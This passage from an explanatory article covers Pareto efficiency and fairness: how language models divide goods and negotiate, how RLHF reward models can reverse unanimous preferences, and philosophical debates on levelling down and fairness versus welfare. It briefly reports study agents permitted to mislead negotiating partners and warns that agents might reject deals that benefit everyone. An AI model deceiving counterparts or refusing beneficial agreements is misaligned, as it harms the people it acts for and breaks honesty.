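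| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 67.4% | 2.4% |

All seven models in the main comparison made 80–85% of the swaps in the first column, far more than people did. Six never made a swap that helped the other pirate at their own expense, and Gemma rarely did. The human figures are rough because only 30 people answered this version, and the percentages in the first and last columns appear to come from about 40 questions each.

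A purely selfish pirate would accept Pareto improvements too, so accepting them doesn't show that a model cares about efficiency. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made almost every swap that helped them and hurt someone else. DeepSeek-R1 behaved more like a pirate seeking Pareto improvements, since it accepted most swaps that hurt nobody but only about a third of those that hurt the other pirate. But its written reasoning on swap questions mostly concerned its own payoff, unless the division was already envy-free.

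The models also had stricter standards than people for a fair share. People accepted 81% of envy-free divisions, and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted all of them. When the division was only EF1 and the participant envied another pirate, people accepted 39% and GPT-5.6-Terra 4%. Han and colleagues warn that an AI agent with such standards might turn down a deal that would leave everyone better off. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because a pirate who called a share unacceptable didn't lose it.

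The wording also mattered here. People found their share acceptable 73% of the time when asked directly, but kept it only 31% of the time when offered a swap. DeepSeek-R1's rate instead rose from 25% to 46%.

### Negotiating without knowing what the other side wants

The models in the division problems were given everyone's values. Negotiators usually know only their own and have to infer the other side's from what it says and offers.

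In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents from two families of language models conduct 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues with five options per issue, so there were 3,125 possible deals. Each side had a private table showing how many points each option was worth. Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, which gave the sides something to trade. They had directly opposed interests on a third issue and wanted the same thing on a fourth, and the fifth mattered little to either.

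The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, but only one of the 154 deals (0.7%) was Pareto-efficient. On average, they left 20.5% of the available joint value unclaimed. The unclaimed share is a better measure of how much they lost, because a deal can miss the frontier by one small detail. A deal picked at random from those that both sides would accept had a 1.1% chance of being efficient and left 24.1% of the value unclaimed, so the negotiated deals captured only 3.6 percentage points more of the value than random ones.

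In 76.6% of the deals, the agents failed to choose the best option on the issue where they wanted the same thing. For example, an employer and a candidate might both want the job to start in June, but settle on May because each assumes the other wants April. Changing the date to June would be better for both, so the deal is Pareto-inferior whatever its other terms are. Human negotiators often make this mistake too.

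To find out why, Li and colleagues questioned the models about the finished negotiations. The models identified the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and recognized the shared interest only 36.9% of the time. The researchers then showed the same transcripts to a model acting as an outside reader with its own points table. It identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its own priorities matched the negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed, so it was partly attributing its own priorities to the negotiator. Dishonesty was not the main problem, since agents allowed to mislead each other left 21.6% of the value unclaimed and honest ones left 19.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

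If poor guesses about the other side cause inefficient deals, better guesses should help. An older experiment in *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) supports this. Pairs of agents divided books, hats and balls, and each agent knew only how much the items were worth to itself. The results cover 44 difficult problems. The last column shows the results when agents followed a step-by-step procedure. In every column, a negotiation that ended without a deal counts as inefficient.

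| | Reached a deal | Efficient | Efficient with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.2% | 43.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| o1 | 75.0% | 45.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 40.9% | 86.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47.7% | 36.4% | 90.9% |

The agent starts with a list of all the values the other side might have, then proposes the division it likes best among those that might leave neither side envious. If the other side refuses, the agent uses the refusal to narrow the list. By the end, the list had shrunk by about 70%, and every negotiation produced a deal. The procedure also told the agents what kind of division to look for, so better guesses about the other side's values may not fully explain the results. It can also go wrong if the other side bluffs.

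Hua and colleagues concluded that all the models outperformed people, but without the procedure, GPT-4o and Opus were less efficient than people. Opus had more trouble reaching deals than finding good ones, since about three quarters of the deals it reached were efficient.

Efficiency also varies with the game. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) covers 160 tasks in which buyers and sellers bargain, and counts a deal as efficient if its total gain is within about 5% of the largest possible. Claude reached efficient deals in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Claude's deals were often lopsided, and both models reached deals that were efficient and reasonably even (no more unequal than about 72 to 28) in only about 8% of tasks. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), several negotiated contracts were on or close to the Pareto frontier when their results were certain, but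 outcomes were more scattered when the results depended partly on chance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models captured more of the available gain in supply chain bargaining.

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) examined a popular negotiation game with 720 possible deals and found that almost every deal the parties would accept is Pareto-efficient. Agents that reach any agreement in this game will therefore nearly always pass the test. To judge a negotiator's skill, we need to know how often a random acceptable deal would pass, as Li and colleagues reported.

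A mediator could avoid much of the guesswork if both sides revealed their priorities to it. A short program could then check all 3,125 deals in Li and colleagues' game and discard the inefficient ones. But the mediator would depend on both sides telling the truth, and they might gain by exaggerating.

### Points and real stakes

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers invented the values and no real person received anything. The Spliddit problems are more realistic because people entered their own values for goods they wanted to divide. The models' answers came closer to EF1 on these problems than on comparable random ones, so results from invented numbers may not apply to real divisions.

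Public decisions often don't come with a table of values. *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (Afane, Wang and Chen, 2025) studied using language models to direct resources for childhood lead testing to high-risk neighborhoods. It ranked neighborhoods with a score based on how many children were untested, how many had high levels of lead in their blood, and patterns in public health coverage. These measure need rather than what each neighborhood would prefer.

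The Pareto criterion would help little in checking a model's answer to such a problem. If every neighborhood could use more tests, any plan that wasted none would pass, as with the kidneys, even one that sent most of the tests to the neighborhoods with the least lead.

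## Do models trained on human feedback respect unanimous preferences?

A chatbot answers questions without a table of what each possible answer is worth to each person. Its behavior comes from training, part of which usually combines many people's judgments, most commonly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In its simplest theoretical form, RLHF ranks responses in a way that respects unanimous preferences, but the form developers can actually use sometimes fails to do so.

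### From comparisons to scores

In RLHF, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers then train a reward model to give each response a single score that predicts these choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

The second step usually relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring x to y depends only on the gap between their scores:

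P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. If one scores higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it scores higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Each comparison adds a loss of log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the other's. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

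This makes sense if there is one true ranking and annotators sometimes make mistakes. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators often disagree because they want different things. A reward model that gives each response a single score then has to combine their conflicting preferences, so it works as an aggregation rule.

Suppose the four plans from the example of majority votes in sequence are now four responses. Ana ranks them x, y, b, a; Ben ranks them a, x, y, b; and Cleo ranks them b, a, x, y. All three prefer x to y, although y won the sequence of votes. Suppose also that these three annotators compare every pair, and that the reward model can give each response any score. The table shows the share of annotators who prefer each response to each rival, and the scores that minimize the loss.

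| | over x | over a | over b | over y | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.53 |
| a | 2/3 | – | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 0.17 |
| b | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 1/3 | 4/3 | −0.17 |
| y | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | – | 1 | −0.53 |

The scores follow the totals because minimizing the loss makes the wins that the scores predict for each response equal its actual wins. Raising x's score slightly changes the loss in proportion to the difference between x's predicted and actual wins, so this difference must be zero at the minimum. Here the scores predict that x wins 59% of comparisons with a, 67% with b and 74% with y, which add up to 2, x's actual total.

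If a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win, every response is compared with the same set of responses. A response with a higher score then has more predicted wins, and since predicted and actual wins match, it has more actual wins too. The total of actual wins is the Borda count, apart from the scale, so the reward model ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 article by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

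The Borda count respects unanimity, so x must finish above y. The scores put x and y in the right order but understate the agreement, predicting that 74% of annotators prefer x to y when all of them do.

The third step uses the scores to change the model's behavior. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original model's probability of giving a response by e^(βr), where r is the score and β measures how strongly developers optimize for it, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The probability of x relative to y rises by a factor of 2.9 with β = 1, and by a factor of about 40,000 with β = 10. A model that originally gave y much more often than x could therefore still favor y after weak optimization, even though the ranking is correct.

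### How everyone's preference can lose

Real reward models have to score responses that no annotator has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the text instead of setting each response's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them. Developers get this kind of model if they freeze a language model's internal representation of a response and train one layer on top of it. In this setting, the trained model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

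The proof uses six responses and two groups of annotators. In a numerical version of it, the two features are a response's extra length and extra accuracy compared with response C. Ana and Ben both value a response at its extra length plus four times its extra accuracy. Cleo only wants short answers.

| Response | Extra length | Extra accuracy | Value to Ana and Ben | Value to Cleo | Learned score |
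|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| A′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| C′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C′ is slightly shorter and more accurate than C, so all three annotators prefer it. They disagree about the other 14 pairs. If they compare every pair, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives a weight of about 0.42 on length and 0.09 on accuracy, so the reward model scores C′ below C.

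The reason is easier to see without A′, B′ and C′. Ana and Ben rank the other three A, B, C, and Cleo ranks them in reverse. The best-fitting scores for these rankings are evenly spaced, 0.47 apart. A and B differ only by one unit of length, so the weight on length must be 0.47. B is one unit longer and one unit more accurate than C, but length already accounts for the whole 0.47 gap between them, so the weight on accuracy is zero. Adding the three near-copies changes the weights only slightly, and C′ loses because it is shorter.

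The unanimous preference for C′ over C pushes the weight on accuracy up, but only weakly, because the two are so alike. Raising that weight to 1 would put C′ ahead by less than 0.01. It would also widen B's lead over C to 1.42, which implies that 81% of annotators prefer B when only two thirds do. The fit would worsen much more for B and C than it would improve for C and C′.

If the annotators agreed about everything, training could widen all the score gaps without limit. When they disagree, wide gaps raise the training loss, so the weights have to stay small. In effect, this limits how far apart training can push the scores, and most of the separation goes to comparisons that are common or that involve very different responses.

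Ge and colleagues proved that for every loss in a broad family, there are features and rankings for which the trained score reverses a unanimous preference. Switching from one of these losses to another therefore doesn't rule out the problem. The family contains every strictly convex loss, and every convex loss that never falls as the gap between two responses' scores moves further in the wrong direction, excluding losses of either kind that are smallest when the two scores are equal. The theorem doesn't cover how often such reversals happen.

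The published proof mistakenly gives the larger group equal weights on the two features. With these weights, C′ would be worth −0.05 to Ana and Ben, so they would prefer C. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof has an incorrect weight and that correcting it establishes the theorem. Giving accuracy four times the weight of length, as in the table, is enough to fix the example.

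### More flexible scores

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) tested whether the problem comes from the weighted sum, which is a very crude way to score a piece of writing, and found that the cause is more fundamental.

They first show that a tight enough limit on the weights can cause a reversal even with only one annotator. Suppose the squares of the weights on length and accuracy must add up to 1, and the annotator cares a lot about accuracy and a little about length. Response A is one unit longer than B, while C is very slightly shorter and very slightly more accurate than B. The annotator ranks them A, C, B. Training puts nearly all the weight on length because this widens A's lead over both B and C. Since C is shorter than B, it then drops below B.

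They then allow the score to be any polynomial in the features up to a fixed degree. For every degree, they construct an example in which the score still reverses a unanimous preference. The examples need more responses as the degree rises, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Each example includes a pair of nearly identical responses. The other responses are chosen so that only one polynomial matches all their ideal scores, and that polynomial ranks the pair in the wrong order. A similar argument works for neural networks with one hidden layer if the size of their parameters is limited. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that larger networks of any fixed size can fail too.

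For any given set of responses, a flexible enough model can give each one its own score, and then the Borda result applies again. But a reward model also has to score new responses, and scores set separately for each training response don't determine what those should be.

Adding more detailed features also won't always make a reward model's scores fit better. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from features that treat different responses as the same, and it shrinks as features become richer. The other comes from circular preferences, like the majorities for a over x, x over b and b over a in the first example, which no single score can fit. Richer features can expose more of these circular preferences because they tell more responses apart. In tests that included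 three real datasets, the total loss from both parts was often smallest with an intermediate number of features. Circular preferences don't break unanimity by themselves.

### Better data or a different rule

In the example with length and accuracy, only one of the 15 comparisons has a response that is both shorter and more accurate than the other, and the difference is tiny. Hollender and Kraiczy show that better-balanced data would solve the problem for weighted sums. Suppose the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and are all the same size. Then training respects every unanimous preference, even about responses nobody has compared, as long as at least two annotators differ.

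The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every annotator likes a certain kind of change, such as making answers shorter and more accurate, but the learned weights don't favor it. Tilting the weights toward this change brings them closer to every annotator's own weights. If the data is evenly spread, closer weights mean a smaller loss for each annotator, so the total loss falls. The original weights therefore can't have minimized the total loss.

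The sizes of the differences can also vary within fixed limits, as long as the variation doesn't depend on the direction or the annotator. But if differences are larger in some directions than in others, unanimity can fail even when the directions are evenly spread. Developers can prevent this by rescaling every difference to the same size before they calculate the loss. Spreading the directions evenly is harder, because a language model's responses tend to vary more in some ways than in others. Developers may have to give rare kinds of comparison more weight or collect new ones, and Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet know how much data would be enough.

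Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule, which they call *Leximax Copeland subject to PO* (PO stands for Pareto optimality). A response's *Copeland score* is the number of rivals that a majority ranks below it. The rule works as follows:

1. Find the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights can rank first without reversing any unanimous preference, and put it first.
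2. Keeping that response first, choose the second in the same way.
3. Continue until every response has a place.

Suitable weights always exist if the features can express each annotator's ranking, because no annotator's own ranking reverses a unanimous preference. The rule adopts Ana and Ben's ranking of the six responses. This puts C′ above C, as everyone wants, but Cleo's disagreement with the other two has no effect. Under Bradley-Terry training, her disagreement at least kept the scores closer together.

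A simpler change is to replace all the labels for a pair with one label for the majority's choice. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that if the reward model can give each response any score and annotators give complete rankings, standard training on these labels ranks responses by their Copeland scores, which are based on how many other responses each one beats by majority. This ranking respects unanimous preferences because if everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has the higher Copeland score.

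Majority labels would also fix the example with length and accuracy, because one set of weights fits all of Ana and Ben's choices. But Ge and colleagues proved that no rule based only on majority results always respects unanimity when scores are weighted sums. Such a rule treats a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote, so when the features force it to reverse some result, it may reverse a unanimous one.

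Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to the weighted sum for each response in the data, because the features may not be able to express anyone's ranking. They look for the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. These corrections don't apply to new responses, so a deployed model would have to rely on the weighted sum alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong.

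They tested both versions on data from a study of AI-assisted deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 groups. The table shows how often the uncorrected weighted sum reversed the group's preference.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry training | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
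| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| With penalty for errors | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in total violations, meaning a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%. The figures imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so unanimous pairs account for only about half a point of this drop. Most of the improvement comes from siding with majorities, a more debatable goal. The researchers also counted errors on the same rankings they used to fit the scores, so the table doesn't show how well the methods would do on new statements.

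### How much the failure matters

Complete agreement becomes rare as the number of annotators grows. If 95% of people prefer one response to another, five random annotators will all agree 77% of the time, but 100 will all agree less than 1% of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept this, but they think a method's failure to respect unanimous preferences is worth studying because unanimous agreement is the strongest evidence annotators can give.

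Unanimous agreement is much more common when the "voters" are a few written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, principles guide the comparisons between responses. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so one might favor the more helpful response and another the less harmful one. Even if three principles agreed only by chance, they would all favor the same response in a quarter of pairs. If the reward model then scored the other response higher, it would contradict every principle the developers had given it.

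The example with length and accuracy needs only two principles, one with twice the weight of the other. But principles are objectives, not people, so such a reversal shows that training failed to do what the developers intended. It doesn't show that training left everyone worse off.

A bad ranking also does not always lead to bad behavior. In the example, strong optimization would make the system give response A, so the order of C and C′ at the bottom would hardly matter. However, the same mistake can affect the top-ranked response. Suppose the second feature measures errors instead of accuracy and everyone's tastes are reversed, so that Ana and Ben dislike length and dislike errors four times as much, while Cleo likes long answers. Everyone now prefers C to C′, which is slightly shorter and has slightly more errors. Training produces the same weights with the signs reversed, so C′ gets the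 highest score. A system that optimizes hard enough will then nearly always give C′, which is Pareto-inferior to C.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) directly study how a system's behavior affects people. In their model, the system repeatedly chooses between two responses, and it picks the higher-scoring one more often as the gap between their scores widens. They assume that people's utilities are weighted sums of the features, and that the system faces the same mix of choices that the annotators labeled. Under these conditions, each person's expected welfare is the same as if a randomly chosen annotator had made each choice.

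A random annotator would never pick C over C′. The trained system picks C about half the time, but on average it makes up for this in other choices. Letting a random annotator decide isn't efficient either, because the labels, like votes on separate chatbot settings, don't record how much people care. Suppose the values in the table measure how much each person gains. A random annotator picks A over B two thirds of the time, and B over C two thirds of the time. If the system always picked B, Ana and Ben would each lose 2/3 on the first choice and gain 5/3 on the second, while Cleo would gain 2/3 and lose 1/3, so all three would gain overall.

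Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that their random-annotator rule is "unanimous", but they mean only that it chooses the best behavior when everyone has exactly the same preferences. This property doesn't cover cases where people agree about one pair of behaviors but disagree about others.

There is little evidence on how often deployed reward models reverse unanimous preferences. The figure of 2.24% comes from weighted sums on top of a general-purpose text representation, whereas developers often train the representation too. Ordinary training data can't settle the question because, as Xiao and colleagues note, usually only one annotator labels each comparison, so a unanimous preference can't be distinguished from one on which people are closely divided. A developer could find out fairly cheaply by asking a panel to label the same few thousand pairs and checking how often the reward model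 reverses the panel's unanimous choices.

### Learning without a single score

*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces scores with a model that learns to predict, for any two responses, what share of people would prefer one to the other. Developers then look for a *policy*, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each response, that no other policy beats. One policy beats another if people prefer a response drawn from the first to a response drawn from the second more than half the time. Voting theorists had already studied such unbeatable policies under the name *maximal lotteries*.

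In the first example, the unbeatable policy gives x, a and b a third of the time each and never gives y. People prefer its response over x half the time, counting a tie as half a win when the policy also gives x, and the same is true for a and b. They prefer its response over y two thirds of the time.

In general, with accurate predictions and no other constraints, Nash learning never gives a response when there is another that everyone prefers. Suppose everyone prefers x to y, and a policy sometimes gives y. A new policy that gives x on those occasions would beat it, because x does better than y against either of the two and at least as well against any third response, since anyone who prefers y to that response also prefers x to it. The old policy therefore can't be the unbeatable one that Nash learning looks for.

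Nash learning also has an advantage in average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. When annotators' choices closely follow their utilities, Nash learning's ratio is about half of RLHF's or less, and no method that sees only the comparisons can guarantee a lower one. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, RLHF's ratio can be far larger or even unlimited, depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare.

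In practice, Nash learning usually includes such a penalty too, so it makes x more likely relative to y than in the original model but leaves y some probability. The proof also assumes that the predicted comparisons are correct. A neural network makes these predictions from features of the text after seeing only a small sample of comparisons, and it may wrongly predict that most people prefer y to x. The policy that is unbeatable according to the predictions may then give y.

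## Can fairness justify an outcome that is worse for some and better for no one?

A designer may deliberately choose a Pareto-inferior outcome because the alternatives seem less fair, whereas a reward model that reverses a unanimous preference does so by accident.

Ana and Ben face such a choice with their three goods. As we saw, they can't share out all three without envy. But if Ana gets the laptop, Ben gets the bicycle and the camera goes in the bin, neither envies the other.

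| Who gets the camera | Payoffs (Ana, Ben) | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (80, 40) | Ben values Ana's share at 60 |
| Ben | (45, 65) | Ana values Ben's share at 55 |
| no one | (45, 40) | none |

The last division is Pareto-inferior to the other two, so anyone who recommends it has to think that preventing envy is worth losing a camera. Many people seem to think so, since most participants in the questionnaire study discarded a good in a similar problem.

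The waste is unnecessary if Ana and Ben can each have the camera half the time, since their payoffs are then (62.5, 52.5) and neither envies the other. Tossing a coin for it gives the same expected payoffs, although one of them will be envious afterwards. The hard case is when they can't share the camera and a fair toss doesn't make the envy acceptable.

### The levelling-down objection

Many people think inequality is bad in itself, and not only because it breeds resentment or gives some people power over others. In *Equality and Priority*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) pointed out that, if this is true, any change that removes inequality is in one way an improvement, even if it benefits no one. Suppose a natural disaster destroys whatever the better-off have beyond what everyone else has. The view implies that this is in one way good, because the inequality is gone. It also implies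 that, in a world where half the people are blind, blinding the other half would be in one way an improvement, even if it did nothing for those who were already blind. Parfit called the appeal to such cases the levelling-down objection.

The objection is that there would be nothing good about blinding people, so egalitarians can't answer it just by saying that they would never blind anyone. Nearly all of them care about welfare as well as equality, so they can agree that blinding people would be wrong and would make things worse overall. Parfit argues in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that we should reject a moral theory if it makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are correct. He still considers the objection strong but not decisive.

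The most direct reply is to accept the consequence, as the philosopher Larry Temkin does in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it's unfair that some people are blind through no fault of their own while others can see. He wouldn't blind anyone, because equality isn't all that matters. Other ideals also have terrible implications when pursued alone. Maximizing total welfare could require torturing an innocent person to give enough other people a tiny benefit, but few people conclude from this that welfare has no value.

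Temkin thinks the objection gets most of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that an outcome is in some way worse than an alternative only if it is in some way worse for somebody. He also thinks the Slogan explains much of economists' confidence that passing up a Pareto improvement is wrong. He gives two main counterexamples to the Slogan.

In one example, there are two possible afterlives. In the first, saints do well and sinners do badly. In the second, nobody is worse off than in the first, but the sinners do better than the saints. Many people think the second is bad in some way, even though it is worse for no one.

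The other case concerns a generation that can either have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If they wait, the parents will be slightly worse off but their children will have much better lives. Children conceived later would be different people, so the children born under the first policy would otherwise never have existed. That policy therefore isn't worse for them or for anyone else, but most people still think the first policy is worse.

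Temkin argues that if these examples refute the Slogan, the objector is left with only a heartfelt denial that equality has value in itself, which isn't an argument.

Parfit replies that the objection doesn't need the Slogan. Someone can believe it's better for wrongdoers to get the punishment they deserve, even if this benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in everyone going blind. Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan itself, arguing that we can understand freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights, but not equality of outcome, in terms of how they affect people.

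Temkin anticipated this kind of defense. If something can be good for people without their feeling it or wanting it, an egalitarian can say that equality is one of those things. Parfit finds that hard to believe, because before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, people in Europe weren't worse off if, unknown to them, people in America had better lives.

Parfit seems right about the Europeans, but this doesn't settle whether unfairness can make an outcome worse without making anyone's life worse. A designer can decide about the camera without answering that question. Even if Temkin is right, his view implies only that there is something to regret about the envy. Choosing (45, 40) is justified only if the value of equality also outweighs the loss to whoever would have had the camera.

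### How much equality has to weigh

Parfit distinguishes between Strong Egalitarians, who think equality can sometimes outweigh a loss that benefits no one, and Moderates, who think it never can.

A simple scoring rule illustrates the difference. Suppose Ana's points are comparable with Ben's, and a system scores each division by the total payoff minus k times the gap between the two payoffs. This is the same as

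(1 + k) × the smaller payoff + (1 − k) × the larger payoff

If k is less than 1, raising either person's payoff raises the score, so the system never picks a Pareto-inferior division. If k is 1, only the smaller payoff counts, so the rule is maximin. If k is greater than 1, any gain to the better-off person lowers the score.

| k | Division with the highest score |
|---|---|
| below 1/2 | (80, 40) |
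| between 1/2 and 5/3 | (45, 65) |
| between 5/3 and 3 | (45, 40), with the camera thrown away |
| above 3 | (35, 35), with the bicycle thrown away |

Parfit shows that Moderates can care a lot about equality. He compares a society where everyone is at 100 with two others, one where half are at 100 and half at 200, and one where half are at 70 and half at 200. If we treat each half as one person and set k to 0.8, the scores are 200, 220 and 166. Moderates accept inequality that makes nobody worse off, but reject a change that lowers one half by 30 to raise the other by 100.

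A Strong Egalitarian with k above 3 leaves both Ana and Ben worse off than at (45, 40) to close a gap of 5 points. It is hard to see who benefits. If inequality makes Ben miserable, his payoffs should already reflect that. If he would rather lose the camera altogether than watch Ana use it, his payoff when she has it is below 40, and throwing it away isn't Pareto-inferior to giving it to her. The designer needs Strong Egalitarianism only if equality matters more than either person thinks it does.

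### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

The conflict extends beyond equality. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defend a theorem they published under the same title in 2001. It applies to non-welfarist methods, which depend on more than how well off each person is. The scoring rule above is welfarist, but the principle that punishment should fit the crime isn't. Someone who holds that principle prefers a legal system whose punishments fit, even if everyone would be just as well off under a system whose punishments never do. A preference for envy-free divisions isn't welfarist either, because envy depends on what people think of each other's shares as well as their own.

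The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose a planner's ratings don't depend only on welfare. Then there are two outcomes, P and Q, that give each person the same utility but have different ratings. For example, Ana and Ben might get 50 each in both, but the planner rates P at 100 and Q at 95 because Ana envies Ben's share in Q.
2. Add a little of something everyone wants, such as money, to each person's share in Q. Call the result Q+. Each person might now have 51.
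3. Assume the ratings are *continuous*, which means that a small enough change in the amount of money changes the rating only slightly. If the gift is small enough, Q+ still has a rating below 100.
4. The planner therefore ranks P above Q+, although everyone prefers Q+.

So this planner violates even the weak form of unanimity. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that nobody who accepts the Pareto principle can give independent weight to merit, desert or any other non-welfarist idea of fairness.

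The theorem shows only that someone who values fairness for its own sake would, in some possible case, give up some welfare for it. It doesn't show that the loss would ever be large. Nor does it imply that welfarist methods are safe, since the scoring rule with k above 1 is welfarist and can still throw goods away. A believer in fair punishment could answer that being willing to give up some welfare is simply what valuing fairness means. The Pareto principle assumes that everyone's agreement should override that value, but the theorem can't prove this assumption.

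### Two ways around the theorem

The legal scholar Howard Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, replied to an early version of the argument by rejecting continuity. Suppose a planner ranks outcomes by total utility and uses fairness only to break ties. P and Q both have a total of 100, and the planner ranks P higher because it's fairer. Q+, which is Q with a gift added, has a total of 102 and ranks above P, as it would with any smaller gift. This planner isn't a welfarist, yet never violates the Pareto principle.

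Chang also proposes a larger role for fairness, as a right that people can give up. Everyone is entitled to the fairest available outcome, and the planner departs from it only if everyone prefers something else. If a change would help Ana and hurt Ben, the planner keeps the fair outcome, even if Ana would gain far more than Ben would lose.

Kaplow and Shavell object that, on this view, the tiniest saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone prefers the saving. If Ana and Ben have a right to P and both would exchange it for an extra dollar, it's hard to say who would be wronged.

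They also objected that Chang's ranking of two outcomes can depend on whether a third is available, because the third may be the fairest. Chang thinks this is normal for rights that people can waive. A tenant may agree to move out for $5,000 only because the tenant could otherwise stay, so whether staying is an option affects how we should judge the deal. Designers who adopt this view still have to decide which outcome is fairest, and that decision matters as much as choosing any other baseline.

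Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang made a different point in a 2003 comment, to which Kaplow and Shavell replied. The theorem covers choices within one society, where people's utility functions are fixed. Without further assumptions, it doesn't show that every society must combine utilities in the same way. Suppose a planner counts Ben's gains double because someone once stole from him. In that society, the planner ranks outcomes using only Ana's and Ben's utilities, with positive weights, and so never violates unanimity. If nobody had stolen from Ben, the planner would have used equal weights, so fairness determines the ranking through the weights.

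Kaplow and Shavell accept the point but call it irrelevant to their purpose, because the ideas of fairness they are attacking don't work that way. People who want punishments to fit crimes want it within their own society, even when a different system would leave everyone just as well off. This reply defends the theorem well, but the concession matters to a designer because a system can consider who deserves what when it sets its weights and still never choose an outcome that is worse for some people and better for no one.

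### Keeping fairness without the loss

Maximin is a natural rule for someone who cares about fairness, but it can be wasteful. Giving Ana the camera (80, 40) and throwing it away (45, 40) both leave the worse-off person with 40, so maximin ranks them equally. *Leximin* fixes this by breaking maximin's ties, comparing the next-worst-off person in each outcome, and so on. It ranks (80, 40) higher because 80 is more than 45.

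Leximin never picks a Pareto-inferior outcome. A Pareto improvement raises at least one payoff and lowers none, so if we list the payoffs from lowest to highest before and after the improvement, the first number that differs must be higher in the second list. Like maximin, leximin chooses (45, 65) when every division of the three goods is available. Its drawback is that it gives absolute priority to the worst-off, so it would choose (40.1, 40.1) over (80, 40), which lowers Ana's payoff by 39.9 points to raise Ben's by 0.1.

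Parfit's *Priority View* is less extreme. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a smaller one to someone worse off. For example, a system could add up the square roots of people's payoffs. Raising someone from 0 to 25 would add 5 to the total, but raising someone from 75 to 100 would add only 1.3. For Ana and Ben, (80, 40) scores 15.3, (45, 65) scores 14.8 and (45, 40) scores 13.0. A rule that gave more priority to the worse-off would favor (45, 65), but a system following any such rule would not throw the camera away, because a gain to anyone always raises the total.

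The Priority View isn't concerned with equality as such. Parfit compares the worse-off to climbers who struggle to breathe because of their altitude, not because other people are lower down. Someone who holds this view therefore sees nothing good in levelling down. Temkin replies that the view doesn't capture what egalitarians care about, since under it even a huge increase in inequality is good if it helps the worst-off slightly. He also notes, following Ingmar Persson, that the view gives equal benefits unequal weight. People who reject equality because they think only benefits to people matter should therefore have doubts about priority too.

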